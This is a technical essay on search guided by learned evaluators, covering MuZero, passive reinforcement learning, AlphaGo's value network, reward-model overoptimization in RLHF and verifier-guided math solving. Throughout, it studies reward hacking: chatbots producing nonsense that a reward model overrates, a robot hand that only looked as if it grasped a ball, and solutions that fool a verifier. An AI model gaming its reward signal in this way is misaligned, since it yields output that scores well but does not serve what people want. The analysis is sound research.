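The network has three parts. The first turns the recent board positions into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second, the dynamics function, takes a hidden state and a possible move and returns a new hidden state and a predicted reward. The third takes any hidden state and returns a policy prior and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position. The search uses nearly the same formula as AlphaZero's, but its tree consists of hidden states instead of positions.

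In training, the program applies the dynamics function to five consecutive moves from a real game. At each step, it adjusts the network to better predict the reward, the search's move probabilities and the game's result. The hidden states do not have to record where the pieces are. Researchers use the term value-equivalent for a model that only has to get rewards and values right.

MuZero lacked the exact rules only during its search. The rules still governed the games it played. It could look up the legal moves in the current position, and the rules determined when a game ended and who had won. MuZero also played as many new games as it needed and trained on the latest million.

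MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, while using less computation for each position it searched. It also set a record on a standard test of 57 Atari video games for learning programs, with a median score of 2,041%, where 100% is the level of a human tester.

Schrittwieser and colleagues then gave the trained program more time to search. In Go, where it had trained with about 0.1 seconds a move, it kept pace with AlphaZero at every thinking time up to ten seconds. In Atari, where it had trained with 50 simulations a move, its score rose until about 100 simulations, then levelled off and fell slightly. They think the learned model was probably less accurate in Atari than in Go.

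The Go result seems to weaken the argument that tree search overcomes a flawed evaluator because it converges on the true game tree. MuZero's search cannot do that, since the network produces every state and value in its tree. The search does not stop at the end of a game, because the network is trained to keep predicting the same result. More search only brings MuZero closer to the best play in the network's version of the game, but in Go this worked as well as searching with the real rules. Exact rules inside the search therefore seem to contribute less to AlphaZero's strength than the argument suggests, at least for searches of up to ten seconds.

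### How far the learned model can be trusted

MuZero's model learns from MuZero's own games, so it may be wrong about other kinds of play. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this on three small problems, training 20 or 30 agents on each: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. From a sample of states, it compared what the model predicted every possible sequence of four or eight actions would earn with what each would really earn.

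The prediction error was smallest for the sequences that the agent was likely to choose, and it grew as the sequences became less likely. In the first two problems, a model from early in training was also very inaccurate about the better play that the same agent learned later. This limits search, which is meant to improve on the agent's current play. If the model's value estimates for better play are too low, searching deeper in the model will not find it.

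He and colleagues also tested search without the policy prior, giving all actions equal probability instead. To isolate the model's contribution, they replaced the value network with random play inside the model. Without the prior, search with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft problem and in Breakout. When they restored the prior, search beat the prior alone in the pole and spacecraft problems, but by much less than with the true rules. In Breakout, search with the learned model never beat the prior.

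Their explanation is that the prior keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is accurate. They measured this directly in the pole problem. With the prior, the search's choices stayed closer to the network's own, and the model made smaller errors along the lines searched. This supports the inference that a policy prior protects search from a flawed evaluator. But the prior also limits improvement, since a search that stays near the agent's usual choices can improve on them only modestly. The problems were small and the agents much smaller than DeepMind's, so we cannot infer from these results how accurate MuZero's model of Go is.

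### AlphaGo's memorized games

AlphaGo, the forerunner of AlphaGo Zero, was the first program to beat a professional at full-size Go without a handicap, winning 5–0 against the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) report in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that their first attempt to train its value network failed.

The data set contained 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet server. The network was trained to predict the winner from a position. On AlphaZero's scale of −1 to +1, a network that always answered 0 would have a mean squared error of 1. The trained network had an error of 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on positions held back for testing.

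Each game supplied about 184 positions on average. Successive positions differ by a single stone, and every position in a game is labelled with the same winner, so the 29.4 million examples contained only 160,000 separate results. A large network can learn to recognise a game from its stones and recall who won, without learning what makes a position good. If Black leads for 200 moves and then loses through one blunder, all 200 earlier positions are labelled as losses for Black. Similar positions from games that Black won would correct this if there were enough games in the data, but 160,000 were too few.

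The remedy was a new set of 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program played against itself. In each game, a network that imitated human players played up to a randomly chosen point, the program made one random legal move, and a stronger network played both sides to the end. Only the position just after the random move went into the training set, labeled with the game's final result. The error was now 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on test positions.

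The two experiments used different test positions, so it is better to compare the gaps between training and test error, which shrank from 0.18 to 0.008. The second experiment changed both the number of separate game results and the players. Silver and colleagues attribute the original gap to shared labels. If they are right, 30 million separate human games would have worked as well, but no such collection existed, and self-play could produce that many games.

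However, DeepMind generated the new data once, before the value network existed, so the data included no positions that a search with that network had favoured and did not correct AlphaGo's search. AlphaGo had another safeguard. Whenever its search reached a new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout, in which a fast, weak policy finished the game. AlphaGo's Elo rating was 2,890 with both, 2,416 with playouts alone and 2,177 with the value network alone. The true results of weak play evidently made up for some of the value network's errors.

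### Watching another agent play

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein linked pairs of kittens so that one walked while the other rode along and saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked developed normal vision. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) ran a similar experiment on programs in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Their agents learned Atari games with Double DQN, a method that does not search. A network estimates Q(s,a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random one. In each pair, an active agent learned from its own play. A passive agent, with the same kind of network but different random starting parameters, trained on the same data in the same order. It played only when the researchers tested it.

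The passive agents generally failed to learn adequately from data that was good enough for their active partners. After 100 million steps, the active and passive agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, on average across 57 games. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training.

In a harsher version, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent normally and then copied it. They stopped training the original but let it keep playing, and trained the copy on those games. The copy started as a strong player and learned only from play like its own, yet its performance quickly collapsed in all but the easiest games.

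Earlier researchers had often blamed bootstrapping, which means training a network on its own estimates. The standard training target for Q(s,a) is

r + γ · max Q(s′,a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Any overestimate in s′ passes into the target for s. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this by giving the passive agent targets computed by the active agent's network. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. They also trained the copied agent without bootstrapping, on the rewards that the games had actually yielded. Its errors on the data fell as they should, and its play collapsed anyway.

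They concluded that bootstrapping makes the problem worse but does not cause it. The cause they propose is the network's guesses about actions that are rare in the data. Several results fit this:

- Passive agents did better when the active agent made more random moves, which put more kinds of action into the data.
- Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes ignored the agent's choice and repeated its last action, made little difference. It adds no new actions.
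- Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse.
- When the passive agent took 10–20% of its data from its own play, the gap shrank substantially. At 50% it vanished.

### Why missing actions look best

Suppose, for example, that an Atari game has 18 actions, the maximum, and the data for some state contain only one of them, which is worth 10. The other 17 are each worth 8, but the network has to estimate their values, and its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the 17 estimates averages about 11.6. There is a 95% chance that at least one is above 10, and then an agent that takes the highest estimate will choose a worse action.

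An agent that plays the game tries the overrated action, gets 8 and lowers its estimate. On average, fewer than three of the 17 guesses are above 10, so the agent goes back to the good action after about three such mistakes. A passive agent never tries the overrated actions, so it keeps its errors. Bootstrapping then spreads the errors to states that the data cover well. With γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the target for the preceding action is about 11.5 instead of 9.9.

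Underestimates are harder to find than overestimates. An agent that undervalues a good action has no reason to choose it, so only deliberate exploration will reveal the mistake.

Pessimistic methods lower the estimates that the data support poorly. In the example, subtracting two standard deviations, or 4 points, from each estimate cuts the chance that a missing action looks best from 95% to about 2%. However, the agent will also ignore most missing actions that are better than the known ones. If one missing action is worth 12, its estimate after the penalty is above 10 only about one time in six. The penalty must also grow with the number of candidates. With 1,000 missing actions, all worth 8, the same penalty leaves a 74% chance that one of them looks best.

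Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, describe several ways to build in such caution. Some methods subtract a penalty from the reward wherever a learned model is uncertain:

r̃(s,a) = r̂(s,a) − λ · u(s,a),

where r̂ is the predicted reward, u measures the uncertainty and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Others keep the new policy close to the one that gathered the data, which is also the idea behind limiting a chatbot's KL divergence from the model it started as. The RAMBO method (2022) trains the model itself to predict bad outcomes for unfamiliar actions. MuZero's prior works in a similar way without an explicit penalty, because it steers the search away from moves that the agent rarely makes.

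### Newer agents with learned models

The 2021 agents had no model of the game, and a model might fill the gaps in fixed data. Chen and colleagues tested this with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model to predict what will happen next and trains its policy entirely on those predictions. They repeated the comparison of active and passive agents on 31 tasks in robot movement, object handling and simple video games.

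The passive agents again did worse on many tasks. In one, which involved steering a point through a maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The places along its route had a median of 650 visits in its data, compared with 54.5 and 37 for the two kinds of passive agent. Chen and colleagues explain that the policy learns to exploit errors in the world model. An active agent then goes where the model wrongly predicts a high reward, and the data from there correct the model. A passive agent ends up in unfamiliar states, where the model predicts badly and the policy makes further mistakes.

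Some passive agents also received an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every training step. This removed nearly all of the loss in some tasks, but a large loss remained in others, so a model that was good enough for one policy could still mislead another.

Passive agents did even worse when Chen and colleagues trained them only on the later, more skilled half of the active agent's experience, because experts visit fewer kinds of state. Training on data from an agent that deliberately explored helped, although in two hard tasks pure exploration data did much worse than ordinary data. Adding a little of the passive agent's own play, about 10%, restored it to the active agent's level. A version that gathered new data only when its world model encountered unfamiliar states needed about 6% on average.

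Fresh play does not remove every error, however. TD-MPC2 is a robot-control program that, like MuZero, searches in a learned model and uses a value network to score where each plan ends. It gathers its own data throughout training, but *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) reports that the program's value network persistently overestimates values in complex tasks such as controlling a simulated humanoid. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) finds that this value network learns how well the policy network would do alone, although search plays better. The search therefore relies on values for weaker play than its own. AlphaZero avoids this because its value network learns from games that the search itself played.

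Learned value networks can also underestimate. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a test of TD-MPC2's value network on episodes played by a stronger agent. After training without search, the network gave almost the same value to every episode and greatly undervalued good play. After training with search, it still underestimated, but by much less. The search tries many random action sequences alongside those the policy network suggests, so it gathers data on actions that the policy network would have neglected.

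### Fresh data matter more than exact rules

These experiments suggest that an agent needs data on its own choices more than it needs exact rules for its search. MuZero searched without being given the rules and still played as well as AlphaZero. The passive Atari agents had true scores and a competent partner's games, but they failed because nothing in their data corrected the actions they preferred.

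The comparison is indirect, because the two experiments used different programs. MuZero's success in Go is also weak evidence about domains that are harder to model, and extra search stopped improving its play much sooner in Atari. Some earlier agents did learn well from fixed data when they had all 200 million steps of another agent's training. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that their passive agents did worse because they learned from only the latest million steps at a time. A larger store of past play helped somewhat, but it mostly delayed the decline.

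All these experiments used exact scores, both for the rewards in the Atari data and for the results of MuZero's games of Go. They therefore cannot show whether fresh data would help an agent if the labels were wrong. A reward model's labels can be wrong, and an agent that gathers fresh data with wrong labels learns those errors.

A reward model trained once is in much the same position as the passive agent. It learns from an earlier chatbot's answers, then scores those of a newer chatbot optimized to get high scores from it. An Atari agent can misjudge at most 18 actions at each step, whereas the number of possible answers is practically unlimited. The calculation with 1,000 missing actions suggests that having so many options makes overestimation worse.

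However, Ostrovski and colleagues found that the passive network played as well as the active one when it shared all but its last layer with it. Reward models may be protected to some extent in a similar way, because they usually start as language models that have already learned from a vast amount of text, so little of what they represent depends on their own small set of comparisons. But the shared layers in the experiment came from an agent that had been playing the same game and correcting its own mistakes.

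## Language models optimized against a fixed reward model

A chatbot in training has none of the advantages that AlphaZero had in Go. To illustrate the difference, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2024) imagined in *RLHF is just barely RL* that DeepMind had trained AlphaGo by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training a chatbot against a reward model. People would pick which of two Go positions they liked better. A network would learn to imitate their choices from perhaps 100,000 such comparisons, and the program would then learn to play moves that lead to positions the network scores highly.

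Karpathy gave two reasons why this would not get far. First, people may like positions that do not lead to a win, so their judgements could mislead the program. Second, and much worse in his view, the program would quickly find positions unlike any in the data that get a very high score but are not good. This is plausible given that AlphaGo's first value network learned poorly from the true results of 160,000 games, and this reward model would have fewer labels, all of them opinions rather than game results.

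He saw the same thing happen to chatbots. A model under training may start to answer many prompts with "The the the the the the", and its developers find that the reward model rates this as excellent. They can add such answers to the reward model's training data, but the chatbot will find other nonsense that scores well, so the developers stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

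Karpathy still considered RLHF worth doing because people find it easier to judge text than to write it. For example, few people can write a good poem about paperclips, but most can choose the best of several. He also observed that nobody had yet convincingly run reinforcement learning on true rewards in an open domain, since there is no objective score for a joke or a summary. Within months, laboratories were training models on true rewards for problems with checkable answers, but jokes and summaries still need a reward model.

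### How a reward model learns, and how far a policy has moved

Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer a to answer b as

1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))),

where r is the reward model's score. A lead of 1 point means that a judge prefers a about 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Only differences between scores matter, so the scores have no natural zero and no ceiling.

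The usual yardstick for how hard someone has optimized against these scores is the KL divergence between the optimized policy π and the original policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(x) · log(π(x) / π₀(x)),

where the sum runs over all answers x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If a policy makes every answer that it still gives ten times as likely as before, and drops all others, the divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats.

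Best-of-n has a KL cost that we can calculate without knowing anything about the reward model. Let u be the share of the original model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which comes to

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

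For large n, the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model is roughly log n − 1. It is 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 nats for the best of 60,000.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Measuring overoptimization precisely takes far more human judgements than researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores served as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing.

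They then optimized a language model of the GPT-3 family, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy. They used both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward as the proxy reward rose. In both cases the gold reward first climbed and later fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, and with the original model's average gold reward set to 0, two formulas fit the curves:

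- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and on the method. The best-of-n formula is a parabola with slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance at the peak and so four times the KL divergence.

To see what this means in samples, take α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration.

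| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Best-of-n overshoots slowly because d grows only with the square root of log n. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

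For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance. This curve falls more gently after its peak, and the gain disappears only at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. On the other hand, it is much easier to travel far. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, which makes d grow in proportion to the steps. Doubling the length of training therefore roughly doubles d, while in the table doubling d from 2 to 4 takes 160,000 times as many samples. (The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small d.)

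Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n both to reach the peak gold reward and to pass it, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same pressure on the reward model. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

With larger proxies, β was lower, so the gold reward declined more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same data did not improve the gold reward, whereas one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially.

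Gao and colleagues attribute the decline, and hence most of β, to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the proxy may learn that longer is always better. A policy trained against it then writes long answers where short ones would do, a problem they had seen in other experiments. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot produce the decline. As in the toy example, it only makes the gains smaller than the scores predict.

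These curves support the first inference drawn from AlphaZero, that search can help even with an imperfect evaluator if the evaluator has learned something. But they contradict the second inference, that more search keeps helping.

### What the synthetic gold reward leaves out

One prompt in the experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, described as a structural weakness that lets water in, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's.

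Gao and colleagues caution that single questions do not follow the average trend, but the example shows a gap in the method. The gold model prefers a laboured answer about road damage to the answer a person would give, and the experiment counts that preference as correct because it defines the gold reward as the truth.

When real people provide the labels, error can enter at two steps. The reward model may misjudge what the labellers would choose, and the labellers may choose something other than what they want. The second problem arose in an earlier OpenAI project, where people rated videos of a simulated robot hand and it learned to look as though it were grasping a ball. Gao and colleagues measured only the first kind of error, and they name this as the main limitation of their work. The real gap between a model's score and what people want is therefore probably larger than their curves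 suggest.

Other simplifications could bias the results in either direction. The gold model and the proxies shared an architecture, so they may have made similar mistakes, which would make the proxies look better than they would against people. The models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for models that can. Their 2022 study used models of at most 6 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

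### How far a fixed set of comparisons can take a search

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean formula for its effect. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the largest achievable gain grows as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence.

Their model is simple. Every possible answer has a true quality, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. The data consist of M comparisons between pairs of answers, and whoever picks the pairs knows neither the qualities nor the prompt to come. A policy sees the comparisons and the prompt and chooses an answer, while staying within K nats of a policy that knows nothing about quality. Its average gain Δ over that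 uninformed policy satisfies

Δ ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The term with M comes from counting the labelled answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The largest of m independent normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log m), and the extra 1 accounts for the option of choosing an unlabelled answer of average quality.

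The term with K comes from an inequality in information theory. For any positive number t, a policy K nats away from an uninformed policy can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The ceiling applies however developers use the comparisons, with or without a reward model. Aouad and colleagues also show that developers can come close to it by taking about √(2M) answers, comparing every pair once and picking the highest-ranked relevant one. When p = 1 and the budget is large, this method gets within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. The same scaling holds when label noise follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

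The ceiling is highest when p = 1, meaning every labelled answer is relevant to every prompt, and K is large enough not to matter. With 600 comparisons, log(1 + 1,200) is 7.09, so the ceiling is √14.2, or about 3.8 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 13.3 and the ceiling is about 5.2, so 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by 37%. Doubling the ceiling from 3.8 would take about a trillion comparisons. If only one labelled answer in 1,000 is relevant to a given prompt, the ceilings for 600 and 300,000 comparisons drop to about 1.3 and 3.6.

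These figures are upper limits rather than measured gains. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Aouad and colleagues ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest gold reward reached with each proxy. A search of that size uses about 8 nats, which by itself limits the gain to 4 standard deviations. To reach the 13.3 nats that 300,000 comparisons could support, best-of-n would need about 1.6 million answers per prompt.

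For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward across ten data sizes. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, one in √M 80%, and a straight line in M 57%. The data clearly rule out √M and linear growth. They don't distinguish √(log M) from log M for this proxy, although with noiseless labels the difference was statistically significant for the two larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues got similar results when they replaced best-of-n with a mathematical idealization of reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. They did not train any policies or use human judges.

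The theory assumes that answer quality follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, but the paper contains evidence against this. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts. All four distributions had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones, and the skew was strongest for a creative-writing prompt. If very good answers are rarer than a normal distribution implies, the real ceilings are lower than 3.8 and 5.2. The close fit in √(log M) does not rule this out, because each curve was fitted with a free height and slope and so does not test the constants in the formula.

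The theory also does not account for the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. In the construction that comes close to the ceiling, the proxy is the best possible estimate of quality given the data. Optimizing harder against such an estimate never lowers quality on average, though the gain stops growing. A trained network is not the best possible estimate, so further optimization against it can make the policy worse after the gains level off.

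AlphaZero avoids this ceiling because its data grow along with its search, and the search determines which positions get labels. Aouad and colleagues instead assume that nobody chooses comparisons based on the policy's behavior, and they leave adaptive collection to future work. AlphaZero's policy prior also improves as it trains, whereas the ceiling of 5.2 standard deviations applies to selection from one unchanging pool of answers. A developer with a fixed reward model can buy more search as computing power gets cheaper, but M stays the same.

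### When a few errors are enormous

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as V + X, where V is the true value and X the error. How much a limit on KL divergence can protect against these errors depends on the tail of X, meaning how fast the probability of an error above t shrinks as t grows. The tail is heavy if this probability shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential function, and light otherwise.

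Suppose a policy behaves exactly like the original, except that it gives an answer with an error above t with probability 5/t. This raises the average error, and so the average proxy reward, by at least 5. The cost in KL divergence is roughly (5/t) · log((5/t)/P(X > t)), where P(X > t) is the original probability of such an answer. It works out very differently for different tails:

| Probability of an error above t | KL cost for t = 100 | KL cost for t = 10,000 |
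|---|---|---|
| Power law, t⁻³ (heavy) | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Exponential, e⁻ᵗ (light) | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Standard normal (light) | 250 | 25,000 |

If the errors follow a power law, the KL divergence needed to reach a given average proxy reward goes to zero as the policy relies on rarer and larger errors. A policy limited to a thousandth of a nat of KL divergence from the original model could still have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward. Its true value would be about the same as the original model's, because it would give the same answers nearly all the time. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for every heavy-tailed proxy reward and every KL limit, and they call the result catastrophic Goodhart.

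With light tails, extreme errors are so rare that producing them incurs a large KL penalty. A policy can reach a high score with a smaller penalty by combining true value with moderate error. Suppose a score of 10 is the sum of two standard normal draws, one for true value and one for error. Two 5s are e²⁵ times likelier than a value of 0 and an error of 10. If the error follows the power law instead, a value of 0 with an error of 10 is thousands of times likelier than an even split. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

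El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached a similar conclusion by studying whether the measure and the goal remain correlated among the highest-scoring candidates. With normal errors, the correlation fades extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If the goal has a fixed range and the errors follow a power law, the correlation becomes negative, so stricter selection makes the outcome worse. By their rule of thumb for that case, keeping fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be harmful even when the overall correlation is 0.99, and choosing the best of ten is already stricter than that.

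These theorems show that bad policies exist within a KL limit, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed KL penalty would more likely raise the reward and the divergence together, and perhaps the true value too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a set value, as some RLHF methods do. Once the average reward is large, a policy at a fixed divergence gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping up the quality of its other answers.

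Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, based on language models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chatbot roughly followed a normal distribution, but its results on random strings of text were ambiguous. The best string found by an automated search for very high scores got 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chatbot. It was so unlike normal text that a chatbot producing it 1% of the time would be more than 13 nats from the original, for an average gain of about 0.02. Choosing the best of 1.7 million ordinary answers would also put the chatbot about 13 nats from the original.

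This somewhat supports the third inference, that the policy prior keeps search where the evaluator is accurate. For a policy that has to stay near normal text, the reward from bizarre strings doesn't make up for how far they are from that text. This fits the bet in the LessWrong debate that a face generator would hardly ever produce a picture that fools a classifier. However, two reward models are a small sample, and the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

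If reward models do have light-tailed errors, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent of the true value, V. In one of their examples, V has a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact when V is outside the range from −1 to 1, and inside that range its error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every value of V. Yet nearly every answer that scores above 6 has a true value between −1 and 1, because about one answer in 1,000 scores that high through error and only one in a billion has a true value that high. Answers that score above 1 have an average true value of about 0.74, and those that score above 3 average only about 0.34. With still stricter selection the average rises again, but it never exceeds 1.

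Real reward models could easily err in this way if people mostly agree on which answers are excellent or terrible but label the ones in between noisily. The policy can exploit such errors with ordinary answers that the proxy overrates, so a prior over normal text gives no protection against them. Gao and colleagues compared a policy of 6 billion parameters with one of 1.2 billion. The larger policy, which had the better prior, started from better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same.

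### Stopping early, capping the reward and using several models

The simplest remedy is to stop optimizing before the peak. Developers usually do this with a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like early stopping. Policies trained with different penalties had the same gold reward at the same divergence, and a stronger penalty only made training converge at a smaller divergence. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but produced no measurable gain in gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

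*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule for when to stop optimizing a proxy reward that provably avoids the decline in true reward. It treats a policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a many-sided solid, and a reward function is a direction in that space. As long as the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true one, moving along it raises both rewards. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it must turn and follow that face, and from then on it may lower the true reward while the proxy keeps rising.

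A developer who can bound the angle between the proxy and true rewards can stop optimizing when the proxy's gain per unit of distance becomes too small to guarantee any true gain. Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it. The rule also gave up between 10% and 44% of the attainable reward on average, depending on the kind of world, because it stops optimization as soon as any plausible true reward might fall.

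The guarantee no longer holds if the developer's bound on the angle is too small. For a language model, estimating the angle would take the costly human judgements that the reward model was meant to replace. Aouad and colleagues suggest a simpler guide: let K grow at the same rate as log(pM). With 300,000 comparisons, this allows 13.3 nats if p = 1 and 6.4 nats if p = 0.001. They describe p as a stylized measure of how well data from one prompt carry over to another, but don't estimate it.

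A developer can also cap the reward. A capped reward has no heavy tail, so it rules out the policies that Kwa and colleagues describe. KataGo's forecast is bounded in the same way, since it cannot exceed 100%. Developers often clip rewards to between −1 and 1 when they train programs to play Atari games, and this does no harm. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap would harm a stock-trading program, which would get the same penalty for losing a little as for losing everything. A cap also does not stop a reward model from scoring mediocre answers slightly too high.

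Ensembles are meant to reduce the errors themselves. The developer trains several reward models, for example from different random starting points, and scores each answer by the lowest of their scores or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Subtracting the penalty is a form of pessimism, like the methods that lower a game-playing agent's estimates for actions missing from its data. Suppose each of five models wildly overrates one answer in 1,000. If their errors are independent, all five overrate the same answer once in 10¹⁵ cases, and taking the lowest score removes the problem. But if all five learned the error from the same comparisons, they overrate the same answer and the ensemble doesn't help.

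Real ensembles probably fall between these extremes, since their members usually share training data and often start from the same language model. The three AlphaZero programs that Grupen and colleagues trained separately on four-by-four tic-tac-toe all had the same weak positions. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles and pessimism reduced overoptimization, including one whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". They also cite a proof that, if the comparisons cover the good answers well enough, a pessimistic policy can succeed where one trained on the best-fitting reward model fails. An ensemble cannot correct errors that the labellers made.

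A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* was less worried, arguing that RLHF "degrades well" when the policy attacks the reward model. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured partly support this. The gold reward falls gradually after its peak, and in the worked example a search 400 times larger than the best one still kept two-thirds of the gain. But the proxy score keeps rising throughout, so developers who watch only that score can't tell when the gold reward has started to fall. To see the decline, they need people to judge the optimized answers.

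## Mathematical reasoning: search guided by learned verifiers

Unlike a joke or a summary, the final answer to a mathematical problem can easily be checked by a program against an answer key, much as the rules of chess determine who has won. Several research teams have therefore tried to apply AlphaZero's method to mathematical problems written in ordinary text. But they have answer keys only for the training problems. On a new problem, the search has to rely on a verifier, a program or model that judges whether an answer is correct. In this work the verifier is usually a neural network that makes mistakes.

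### A verifier trained on final answers

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. They trained a language model, the generator, on 7,500 of these problems and their worked solutions, then had it write 100 new solutions to each. They marked every solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, which gave 750,000 labels. They then trained a second language model, the verifier, on these labels to predict the probability that a solution is right. It makes a prediction after every token (a word or part of a word), so it can also score an unfinished solution.

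For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions, and the one the verifier scored highest became the answer. With a generator and verifier of 6 billion parameters each, this method slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that wrote a single solution. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain with making the model 30 times larger.

They then varied the number of solutions per problem. Accuracy rose up to 400 solutions and fell beyond that, which they attributed to the growing risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". Best-of-400 sampling has a KL divergence of about 5 nats from the generator. Extra solutions can't remove a correct one from the pool, so accuracy must have fallen because the verifier ranked a wrong solution above the correct ones more often as the pool grew.

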